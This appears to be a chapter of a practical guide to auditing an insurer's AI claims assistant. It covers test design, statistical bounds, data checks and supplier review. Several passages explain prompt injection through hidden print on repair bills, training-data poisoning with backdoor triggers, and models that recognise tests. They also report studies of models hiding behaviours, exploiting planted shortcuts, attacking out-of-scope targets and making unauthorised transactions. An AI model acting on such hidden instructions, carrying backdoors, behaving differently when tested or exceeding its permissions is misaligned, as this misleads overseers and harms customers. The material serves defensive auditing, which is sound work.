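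On day 8 the assistant's owner receives the draft and has until midday on day 9 to reply. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. If the engineers can show that a customer's policy had lapsed, the refusal was right and the auditors must recount. If the claims director only thinks that 32 wrongful refusals is a good result for the industry, the auditors keep the finding and record the director's view beside it.

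Mozilla recommends fixing high risks within seven days and medium ones within 90. Those periods suit a service that is already running. For a launch, the auditors need to say which problems the insurer must fix before the first real claim and which it can safely fix later.

The decision-maker should know the worst findings before the meeting on day 10. Otherwise people are likely to spend the hour arguing about the evidence instead of deciding whether to launch, delay or launch with conditions. Somebody may also bring encouraging results from a small pilot. CDDO's guide warns public bodies not to treat a successful pilot as proof that a service is ready to go live, and insurers should be equally careful.

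### Independence, and who may overrule the auditors

In theory everyone agrees that auditors should be independent, but official guidance can be vague about what this means. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in 2026, recommends testing by people independent of the project team without saying how independent they must be. They propose four grades:

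| Grade | Who does the audit |
|---|---|
| 0 | The people who run the system |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access |

The insurer's auditors fall between 1 and 2, because they belong to the company but report to its board. Their pay should not depend on the launch. Gomez and colleagues also suggest combining an internal team with outside specialists, which could make the tests more credible without giving an outside firm every customer file. But the insurer would have to arrange this before day 1.

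The auditors' tools can weaken their independence too. If they check the assistant's recommendations with a language model from the same family as the assistant's, both models may misread the same policy clause. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade the tools and the evidence as well as the auditors, and give the whole audit the lowest of the three grades. They do not count a tool as independent if nobody will say which model it uses.

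By one calculation, an internal team using a same-family model and the provider's logs would find and report only 5.9% of the missed faults of the kinds it could detect at all. This figure comes from chosen assumptions, not measurements of real audits, so the insurer should not use it as a forecast. The underlying worry is still reasonable, and a person can address it with little effort by rechecking the most important results by hand, including each of the ten wrongful refusals.

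Nobody in the claims department may change a finding. Unless the law forbids it, the executive who signed the scope can launch the system despite a bad finding. The executive must then accept the risk in writing, much as Cisco's vice presidents do, and the finding stays in the report. If the head of internal audit thinks the executive is accepting too much risk, they can take the matter to the board.

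Ghanem and Al-Bander also propose that a named person, never an AI system, issue the audit's opinion and have the authority to withhold it. At the insurer, this would be the head of internal audit. If the claims director insists, on day 9, on changing "fails" to "needs improvement", the head of internal audit can refuse to sign. The executive must then decide whether to launch without an audit opinion.

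## Testing the model

On day 3, one of the insurer's three auditors gets a working copy of the claims assistant. Fieldwork ends on day 7, so the auditor must decide which tests to run first and how many cases each needs. Most tests should cover the whole assistant, from scanned form to recommendation.

A test result holds only for the conditions tested, as Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues explain in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026). They want auditors to start from a specific claim that names the system, the behaviour, the acceptable result and the conditions. For the insurer, one such claim is that the frozen version of the assistant wrongly recommends refusal on no more than 2% of scanned home claims like last year's.

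### What to test, and in what order

| Order | Test | Cases | What the auditors can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Errors on the real task | 500 recent claims, drawn at random | An error rate, with a range |
| 2 | Severe failures | The same claims, plus cases built to cause trouble | That a fault exists, or an upper limit on how common it is |
| 3 | Differences between groups | Extra claims from small groups; pairs that differ in one detail | Whether there is a large difference |
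| 4 | Hostile and odd inputs | Hidden instructions, bad scans, missing pages | Which of these inputs cause errors |
| 5 | Actions without approval | The assistant's permissions, then attempts to exceed them | What the assistant is able to do |

The auditor tests ordinary claims first because they take the longest to check. The assistant can process 500 claims in a few hours, but someone then has to decide which recommendations were wrong. The insurer's original decisions do not settle this, since some may also have been wrong. If the assistant recommends refusing 60 claims, a senior handler from outside the project rereads all 60 without knowing the original outcomes. At 15 minutes each, this takes 15 hours, and the auditor can run the other tests in the meantime. None of the 500 should be among the 60,000 training claims, because the model may have learned the answers to those.

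A severe failure is one that could justify stopping the launch after a single case, such as putting one customer's bank details in another's file. A random sample may contain few situations where this could happen, so the auditor also builds test cases, such as two customers with the same name and street who have claims open in the same week.

The most important hostile input is a document with hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A claimant could add a line of tiny, pale print to a repair bill, telling the assistant to recommend payment. The scan reader would turn the line into text, and the model might follow it. The insurer's written review rule covers refusals, so a payment obtained this way might get much less human scrutiny.

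A model can resist one set of attacks very well and another less well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in the company's own test of instructions hidden in outside content. The security firm Gray Swan used a different set of 1,810 attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of up to 15 attempts per scenario would succeed. Fraudsters can submit more than one bill, so the auditor should try several versions of each attack and report how many it took for one to succeed.

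Unusual inputs can come from ordinary users as well as attackers. The auditor might try an upside-down scan, a receipt in another language and a claim with a page missing. The right response is often to refer the claim to a specialist.

For the last test, the auditor should start with the permissions of the assistant's software account. If the account cannot issue payments or send letters, a hidden instruction cannot make the assistant do either. Written rules are weaker protection. In simulated office work, OpenAI found a 38.0% rate of unauthorised transactions for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. With a written policy on when to ask for approval, the rate fell to 7.4%, and Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Because the policy did not prevent every unauthorised transaction, an insurer that doesn't need its assistant to make payments should remove the permission.

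### Why published scores are not enough

The open-weight model's download page may list excellent scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Those scores were measured before the insurer fine-tuned the model and connected it to a scan reader and a policy store. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto et al., 2026) points out that adapting a model to a field creates failures that only an audit in that field would find.

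A model can also score high because it saw the test material during training, which is called contamination. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known software flaws, OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built a private version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

Some benchmark questions are also faulty. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used AI models to look for problems in published benchmarks, including BIXBench, which tests biological data analysis. One BIXBench task asked for a type of analysis without specifying which version. An insurer can reasonably use benchmarks to choose between base models, but it needs to test the model on its own claims to find out how often it would wrongly refuse a customer.

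### How much a small test can prove

Suppose that after the first 300 claims, the auditor has seen no case of one customer's details in another's file. The true rate could still be above zero. If each claim has a probability *p* of failure and the tests are independent, the probability that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

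(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 clean tests, the bound is about 1%, or 40 of the insurer's 4,000 claims a month. If the assistant leaked details in 1% of claims, the auditor would have about a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean results.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Claims a month |
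|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 380 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 118 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 40 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 1 |

Showing that leaks happen no more than once a month would therefore take 12,000 tests without a leak, or three months' worth of claims. For a failure this serious, the auditor would do better to examine how the software keeps customers' files apart.

The same 300 claims include six wrongful refusals, or 2%. To find the range of true rates compatible with this result, the auditor can use the Wilson interval:

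[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the observed rate, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Six failures in 300 claims give a range of about 0.9% to 4.3%, or 37 to 172 wrongful refusals a month. The remaining 200 claims add four more failures. Ten failures in 500 give the narrower range reported earlier, 1.1% to 3.6%.

Many people use a simpler textbook formula, *r* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), which would give 0.4% to 3.6% for the first 300 claims. It works poorly for small tests and rare failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) checked the formula on simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a test finds no failures, the formula gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the system never fails.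 Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) describes a shortcut in which the auditor adds two passes and two failures to the results, then uses the textbook formula. For six failures in 300, this gives a range of 0.8% to 4.4%, which is close enough for most purposes.

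The test of the handlers used only 40 claims, so the Wilson interval for their 60% catch rate is wide, about 45% to 74%. The managers' assumption of 75% is just outside this range. If the assistant makes 80 mistakes a month, between 21 and 44 would get past the handlers, so the insurer would exceed its limit of 20 even at the low end.

The estimate of 80 mistakes a month is also uncertain. The 500 claims give a range of 44 to 146, so if handlers caught 60% of the mistakes, between about 18 and 58 would get through. The low end is within the limit but the high end is not, so neither the auditors nor the insurer can prove whether the assistant would stay within it. The risk committee should decide before testing whether the best estimate or the upper end of the range must meet the limit. Here the assistant fails under either rule, because even the best estimate is 32.

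These calculations assume that the tests are independent and representative. If all 300 claims came from one storm, they would involve similar damage and the same few repair firms, and the true uncertainty would be larger than calculated. Running one claim ten times shows how consistent the assistant is, but the ten runs still count as one claim. If the engineers fix a fault during the audit, the auditor should retest with fresh claims, since the fix may work only on the old ones.

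### Testing for differences between groups

Suppose mobile homes account for 5% of claims. A random sample of 500 would include about 25 of them, and even if all 25 passed, the upper bound on the failure rate for mobile homes would be 11%. To lower that bound to 1%, the auditor would need 300 mobile home claims, all passing. Doing the same for four groups would take 1,200 claims.

Comparing groups takes an even larger sample. If the assistant wrongly refuses 2% of claims in one district and 4% in another, the auditor needs about 1,140 claims from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A ten-day audit may find no significant difference only because its sample was too small, so the report should include the uncertainty range for each group's rate.

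Deliberately testing more claims from a small group also distorts the overall rate. Suppose the auditor tests 300 mobile-home claims and 300 others, and finds 18 and 6 wrongful refusals. The raw total is 24 in 600, or 4%, but mobile homes make up half the sample and only 5% of real claims. The correct overall estimate is:

(0.05 × 6%) + (0.95 × 2%) = 2.2%

That is 88 wrongful refusals a month, not 160.

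Paired tests need fewer claims. The auditor runs each claim twice, changing only the address, and counts how often the recommendation changes. This isolates the effect of the address but misses indirect causes. For example, customers in poorer districts may send more photographs of crumpled receipts, which the scan reader often misreads. The auditor needs real claims from those districts to detect this problem.

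### Tests that try to cause failure

Suppose the auditor adds hidden instructions to 40 repair bills and 12 of them change the assistant's recommendation. The attack works 30% of the time, so if ten claimants a month tried it, about three would succeed. The test doesn't measure how many claimants will try it, so the auditor can't tell from the test alone what share of all claims will go wrong.

Misbehaviour rates can be far higher in tests designed to provoke it than in everyday use. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut outside the permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Sol in 0.135% of them. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tests cover different kinds of misbehaviour,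 but it would be badly wrong to take 55.4% as an everyday rate.

The 3/*n* rule can't be used to estimate everyday risk from hand-picked attacks, even if all of them fail. Astra never attacked the planted shortcut in a deliberately difficult test, but OpenAI warns that this is limited evidence about other situations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested Astra in a different simulated hacking exercise, and the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When its instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

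The insurer can still use these tests to prove that a weakness exists, compare two versions of a system, and check whether a repair worked. To estimate how often the system fails in everyday use, the insurer needs to test it on ordinary claims.

### How much access auditors need

An auditor with black-box access sees only a system's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also includes the model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). Owotogbe and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to material such as code, documents and internal test results. The insurer's auditors have white-box access to the language model because the insurer holds a copy, but they probably have only black-box access to the vendor's scan reader.

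More access to a model may not be the most useful thing for an auditor to negotiate for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares what auditors gain from more access, data and computing power. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. For each task, they varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was. They then looked for combinations that worked equally well, to see whether an auditor could make up for a lack of one resource with more of another.

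The number of queries mattered more for estimating fairness gaps than for any other task. The researchers built 1,650 small models and used the probes to estimate how much each model's average predictions differed between two groups. With reasonably large probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, which even a black-box auditor can see.

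Detecting manipulated answers depended much more on access. Here a dishonest developer ran a different input through the model and presented the result as the answer to the auditor's query. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen manipulated answer above a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes with access to only the final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the last internal layer another 0.06, and the first layer 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little further.

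The researchers used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters for lie detection. Access to one internal layer raised the average score by 0.13, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90. With access to one layer, they scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

Those probes were tested on the same kind of lie they were trained on. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on familiar lies but only 0.67 on new kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge of a dangerous subject. More training data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie. An auditor should therefore not treat a lie detector's good score as evidence that it will catch whatever lies a new system tells.

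Goyal and colleagues used small, artificial models for the first two tasks and benchmark data for the third, so their exact trade-offs may not apply to a claims assistant. But the fairness result suggests that the insurer's auditor should use spare time to check more claims rather than examine the model's weights. The manipulation result is a reason not to rely on answers passed on by the scan reader's vendor. The auditor should send test scans directly to the version the insurer will use.

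### Using AI to find faults

AI can help auditors think of attacks, but they may trust its judgement too much. Park and colleagues gave 71 students 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it to try to make a shopping assistant fail. Most had never done this kind of testing. On average, 4.0% of their attacks succeeded without help and 14.2% with it. The help also led them to try more varied strategies, although 35 students had no success either way.

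The AI that judged the results flagged failures in 275 of 310 exchanges, while the researchers counted 51 successful attacks. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, but some participants also complained that the AI flagged harmless answers. The students recorded the same type of failure as the AI in 96% of the flagged exchanges. Another AI tool drafted reports, and the students submitted 150 of 160 unchanged.

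The insurer's auditor could ask an AI for 100 ways to hide an instruction in a bill, then judge the assistant's responses before looking at the AI's verdicts on them. An unedited AI-written report should count as a draft.

AI agents can also investigate a model by themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to avoid admitting them. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. The investigator had ten guesses in each run, so these figures overstate how reliably it could identify the behaviour.

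White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. One that altered a model's activations to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards, so newer models may do better. But the researchers also found that the investigator could fail to make proper use of good evidence from a tool.

The choice of tool also affects which faults an investigator finds. With summaries from Petri, a program that runs automated test conversations, the investigator detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. An automated search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if the auditor used only one tool, but if it finds a fault and a person reproduces it, that is good evidence of a problem.

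### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently with real users. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. The models also readily recognised most of the published benchmarks in the study, which is another reason to use the insurer's own cases.

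This ability doesn't show that a model will notice a test without being asked, or change its behaviour if it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signals inside all six models it studied that distinguished test prompts from real ones. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-related behaviour, though the direction varied between models. It also cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had little effect on their answers.

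Models' ability to recognise tests is already limiting what evaluators can conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Reading a model's reasoning only partly solves the problem, because Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model does not always express this awareness.

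Realistic tests help limit the effect of a model recognising that it is being tested. When OpenAI replayed its staff's past tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them. After OpenAI excluded tasks where either Astra or the comparison model, Sol, showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra is therefore less likely to have done better only because it recognised the test, although unexpressed awareness could still have affected the result.

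The model's ability to recognise tests is probably a smaller concern for the insurer, whose main problem is misread bills and misapplied policies. The auditor can still easily reduce the risk by using the system prompt planned for launch and testing with real claims in their original formats, rather than invented ones with obviously fake names and addresses.

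## Checking the data

While one auditor tests the assistant, a colleague has days 3 to 5 to check its data. The assistant depends on four sets of data, some much easier to check than others.

| Data | What the auditor can check in three days | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the base model's publisher trained it on | Documentation, licence, the model's ancestry | Nearly all of the text |
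| The 60,000 past claims for fine-tuning | Origin, rights, personal data, labels, coverage, overlap with test claims | Whether most of the old decisions were fair |
| Policy documents that the assistant looks up | The version of every document and who can edit it | How the model will read an ambiguous clause |
| Live claims and logs | Settings for storage, access and deletion | What customers will send after launch |

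NIST's Privacy Framework is a good source of criteria for this work. Like the AI framework, it is voluntary and is mainly a list of outcomes. NIST (2026) finalised version 1.1 on 8 December. *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new section on AI covers training data collected without consent, models that infer sensitive details about people, and bias that passes from training data into decisions.

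The outcomes cited below are from the draft *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (Anderson, Gilbert and Grayson, 2025). NIST was then considering renumbering them, so auditors should take the identifiers from the final text. Data Governance Signal's *NIST finalises Privacy Framework 1.1* notes that the implementation guidance is still to come, so auditors must decide for themselves what evidence to request.

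The draft's first group of outcomes, ID.IM-P, calls for an inventory of what data an organisation processes, where, why and about whom. The auditor can sketch one in an hour at a whiteboard with an engineer. The exercise often reveals copies that nobody mentioned, such as a second set of the 60,000 claims on a contractor's laptop.

### The base model's training data

The insurer downloaded the base model's weights but not the text it was trained on, so the auditor can check very little here. They can read the publisher's documentation and licence, and find out whether the model is really a "base" model. CNIL, the French data protection authority, has a tool for tracing the ancestry of open models, and points out that people download these models, specialise them with new data or combine them, and publish the results. If the insurer's model is someone else's modified version of an older one,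 its documentation may describe only the last round of training.

This check takes an hour or two. After that, the auditor should record the training data as unknown and rely on tests of the finished assistant for the rest.

### Where the 60,000 claims came from

The auditor asks for the query that produced the training file, its date, and the name of the person who approved it. The draft framework calls for such records of origin under CM.AW-P6. The query also shows which claims the engineers left out. If they dropped disputed claims because the files were too long, the model was trained on few of the hardest cases.

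The insurer may not have the right to train a model on its customers' data, because they provided it to get a claim paid. The data protection impact assessment should name training as a use and give a legal basis for it. The auditor should also check whether the data includes material from other people, such as surveyors' reports, witness statements and photographs of a neighbour's house.

In minutes, software can search all 60,000 claims for bank account numbers and other details with a fixed format. If it finds any, the engineers should explain why the model needs them, since an account number doesn't help decide whether a policy covers a burst pipe. Names and illnesses in free text are harder to find automatically, so the auditor notes them while reading a sample.

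An insurer could avoid some of this by training on artificial claims that resemble the real ones. Anderson and colleagues warn that generating such data can distort its patterns and introduce new biases, which the model may then learn.

A model can also memorise personal data and repeat it. In a simple test, the auditor gives the assistant's model the opening lines of 100 claims from its training data and 100 claims that were not in it, then counts how often the model completes the policy number correctly. The second group shows how often the model succeeds by guessing. It would be a serious finding if the model completed seven policy numbers correctly in the first group and none in the second.

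PANAME, an open-source tool that CNIL and three other French public bodies released on 7 December 2026, makes such testing more systematic. Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, recalls that ChatGPT once reproduced data simply because it was made to repeat the word "poem". PANAME's attacks include membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, and reconstruction of the data itself. The insurer holds the weights, so it can run both the white-box and black-box versions. About thirty companies tried the tool before its release, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*, and its makers stress that a clean result does not rule out leaks.

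Memorisation complicates deletion too. A customer may have a right to have their data erased, but deleting their row from the training file doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. The insurer should at least be able to say when it will next retrain without that row.

### Wrong labels

Each training claim is labelled with its outcome (pay, refer or refuse). Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give the labelled answer on similar claims, so a wrong label teaches it a wrong answer.

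The auditor draws 200 of the 60,000 claims at random and compares each label with the letters and payments in the claim's file. At five minutes each, this takes about 17 hours. Ten of the labels (5%) are wrong. By the same interval formula as in the model tests, the true rate is probably between 2.7% and 9.0%, or about 1,600 to 5,400 training claims.

It also matters which labels are wrong. Suppose 24 of the 200 claims are labelled "refuse", and six of the ten errors are among them. In all six, the insurer refused the claim at first and paid it after an appeal, but the training file contains only the first decision. So a quarter of the "refuse" labels in the sample are wrong, but because there are only 24, the rate in the whole training file could be anywhere from about 12% to 45%. These errors all push the model towards refusing valid claims and may explain some of the ten wrongful refusals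 in the 500 test claims.

Once the auditor knows the cause, a larger sample is unnecessary. An engineer can match the whole training file against the appeals records and correct every label of this kind. Retraining would then produce a new version of the assistant, which would need new tests. Retraining and testing are unlikely to fit into the rest of the ten days.

Experienced handlers can disagree about when to refer a claim to a specialist, so some labels have no clearly right answer. The auditor can give two handlers the same 30 claims to label. If they disagree on six, the insurer should first decide what its rule is.

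### Correct labels and unfair decisions

A label can accurately record a bad decision. Suppose a claims manager distrusted roof claims from one district and for several years had handlers refuse any without a dated photograph, although the policy did not require one. Handlers refused 60 of 1,000 valid claims from that district, compared with 20 of 1,000 from elsewhere.

All 80 labels are correct, since the insurer did refuse those claims. But the model's answers match the training file better if it refuses more often in that district, so fine-tuning makes it more likely to refuse there. The model will still apply the rule even if the manager left years ago.

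Comparing the assistant's answers with old decisions would hide the problem, because each repeated unfair refusal would count as correct. Removing addresses from the claims may not help much, because the name of a local repair firm or a type of roof common in the district can still identify the district.

The auditor needs someone to judge the old refusals on their merits. A senior handler can reread 50 from each of two districts, with the addresses and outcomes hidden and some paid claims mixed in so that the outcome isn't obvious. The refusals alone take 25 hours at 15 minutes each, and a sample this small would reveal only a large difference. Comparing how often appeals succeed in each district is quicker, because the insurer already has those figures. But they leave out everyone who never appealed, and the customers with the least time and money may be the least likely to appeal.

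### Missing groups and repeated claims

Coverage is quicker to check than fairness because software can count all 60,000 claims. If mobile homes account for 5% of current claims, about 3,000 of the training claims should involve them. A count of only 600 would be a good reason to add more mobile home claims to the model tests, though it would not prove that the assistant handles them badly.

The auditor should also compare dates. If the insurer rewrote its storm cover two years ago, a refusal that was correct before the change may be wrong now.

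Any count of past claims leaves out people who gave up halfway through the form or never claimed because they expected a refusal. The complaints adviser may know who they are.

The auditor also checks whether any test claims are in the training file. Matching claim numbers finds exact copies, but a reopened claim may have a new number, and two neighbours with the same burst pipe may have sent in the same surveyor's report. Comparing the text of the claims finds most of these cases.

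Suppose the engineers tested an earlier version on 1,000 claims and reported 16 wrongful refusals, or 1.6%. If 200 of those claims were also in the training file, and the model got all 200 right, the 16 errors came from 800 new claims, a rate of 2%. The easiest way to prevent this overlap is to test on claims that arrived after the engineers exported the training file, and to remove any that are reopened older claims.

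### Policy documents and logs

A change to the policy store affects the next claim without any retraining. The auditor gets the official list of policy wordings from the legal department and uses software to compare every document in the store with it. This might show, for example, that three of 400 documents are old versions. The auditor then runs claims from before and after each change in wording through the assistant to see whether it applies the right version.

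They also ask who can edit the store. Under PR.AA-P5, the draft framework calls for least privilege and separation of duties. Here, people should have only the access their work requires, and the person who changes a document should not also approve the change. If 40 employees can edit the store unchecked, any one of them can change the outcome of hundreds of claims by altering a clause.

Few live logs exist before launch, so the auditor mainly checks settings. A good test is to submit an invented claim under an unusual name, then ask an engineer to find every place where the name appears. These might include the claims database, the assistant's log, a backup and the scan reader vendor's servers. The auditor then asks the engineer to delete the claim and searches again. This is a much better test than reading the policy for CT.DM-P5, under which organisations destroy data according to their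 policy.

To answer an appeal, the insurer needs logs of what the assistant recommended, which clause it cited, which version was running and what the handler decided. It does not need another copy of the customer's bank details. CT.DM-P9 in the draft framework likewise combines log-keeping with holding as little personal data as possible.

The auditor should also ask whether the engineers plan to train the next version on these logs. Handlers currently let through 32 wrongful refusals a month. Unless appeals corrected them, a year of logs would contain 384 valid claims labelled "refuse", and the next model would learn to repeat the current model's mistakes.

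### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means planting or altering records to change a model's behaviour. The planted records often create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a contractor who prepares the training file is working with a dishonest repair firm. The contractor adds claims whose inflated bills contain an unusual phrase, and labels them all "pay". The assistant then handles ordinary claims normally but recommends payment whenever the phrase appears. The 500 ordinary test claims would almost certainly not reveal this.

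NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), helps auditors find where such an attack could happen. It classifies attacks by stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) is taking comments on the draft until 18 December, so for now auditors should cite the 2025 edition by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. For the insurer's data, the most useful question is who can add to or change each part of it. Any claimant can send in a document, but only a few employees and contractors can change the training file.

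Random sampling is weak protection. Suppose 250 of the 60,000 records are plants. The probability that a sample of 200 contains none of them is about

(1 − 250/60,000)^200 ≈ 0.43.

The auditor would therefore miss them all 43% of the time. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the auditor would need a sample of about 715. The auditor would still have to recognise it, and a competent attacker would make it look like an ordinary claim.

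The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

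Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught an existing model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The insurer can't treat 250 as a threshold, because the experiments covered only a few simple behaviours, and approving one firm's inflated bills might take more examples or fewer. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and in one experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. But the insurer should not assume that a few hundred bad records are harmless just because the other 59,750 are fine.

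Adding clean data can even make poisoning worse. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. The model fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name Michael, and never in response to the other prompts.

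Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name always appears together with the number task, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly links German to the task. The clean lists have the same task without the name or any link to German, which leaves the name as the likelier cue. In their simplified statistical model, the strength of the backdoor is

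*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*)),

where *P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* is the number of clean ones, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give a strength of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 0.76.

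The language experiments used two small models, poisoned data that the researchers made themselves, and mostly a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model. The type of clean data mattered too. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. In other runs, enough poisoned data worked without any clean data.

The insurer should not approve batches of data separately. Suppose 5,000 of the training claims came from a smaller company the insurer had bought. Engineers might fine-tune a copy of the model on those 5,000, see nothing odd and accept them. But the same batch could have a different effect when mixed with 55,000 similar claims, and the smaller company's claim-number format might be the trigger. This could happen without an attacker if the smaller company had been unusually harsh. The auditor should test the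 model trained on the full mixture and include claims in each company's format. Clarke and colleagues also suggest standardising such formats before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested this.

Training data can pass an automatic safety screen and still make a model misbehave, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

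### Checking every record's origin

Tracing where records came from works better than reading a sample of them, because software can check the whole file. Every row should have a claim number that matches a claim in the insurer's claims system. A row without a match was either added by mistake or planted deliberately. The software then compares each label with the decision in the system, which reveals any labels that someone changed after the export. This comparison would not have found the six successful appeals, because the claims system and the training file both held the first decision.

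The auditor also needs to know who could edit the file between export and training. If the file sat for a month in a shared folder that 30 people could edit, and nobody logged the changes, the auditor cannot rule out tampering. For the next version, the insurer can give write access to one or two people and have someone else start the training.

Comparing versions of the training file shows whether anyone with access changed it. When the engineers export the file, they can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. If the hash is the same when training starts, the model learned from the file they exported. If nobody kept a hash, they can run the export again and compare the two files row by row. Suppose 912 rows differ, and a script that removed phone numbers accounts for 900 of them. Reading the other 12 is a much better use of the auditor's hour than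 reading 12 claims at random.

These checks do not help if someone altered the claims system before the export, or if a fraudster submitted real claims that already contained the trigger. To look for alterations, the auditor can ask for the claims system's change log. They can also search the training file for unusual phrases that nearly always appear with the same label. Most of these phrases will be innocent, such as the name of an honest repair firm, but the auditor can put the suspicious ones into test claims and see whether the recommendation changes.

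## Checking suppliers and third-party components

The third auditor spends days 3 to 5 on the parts of the claims assistant that other companies made or run, and starts by listing them. Everyone at the insurer remembers the base model and the scan reader, but the engineers may forget the script that loads the model, the free software libraries it depends on, or the cloud company that rents them the servers.

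| Part | What can go wrong | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | An impostor published them, someone altered the file, or the licence forbids this use | Publisher's account, file hash, licence |
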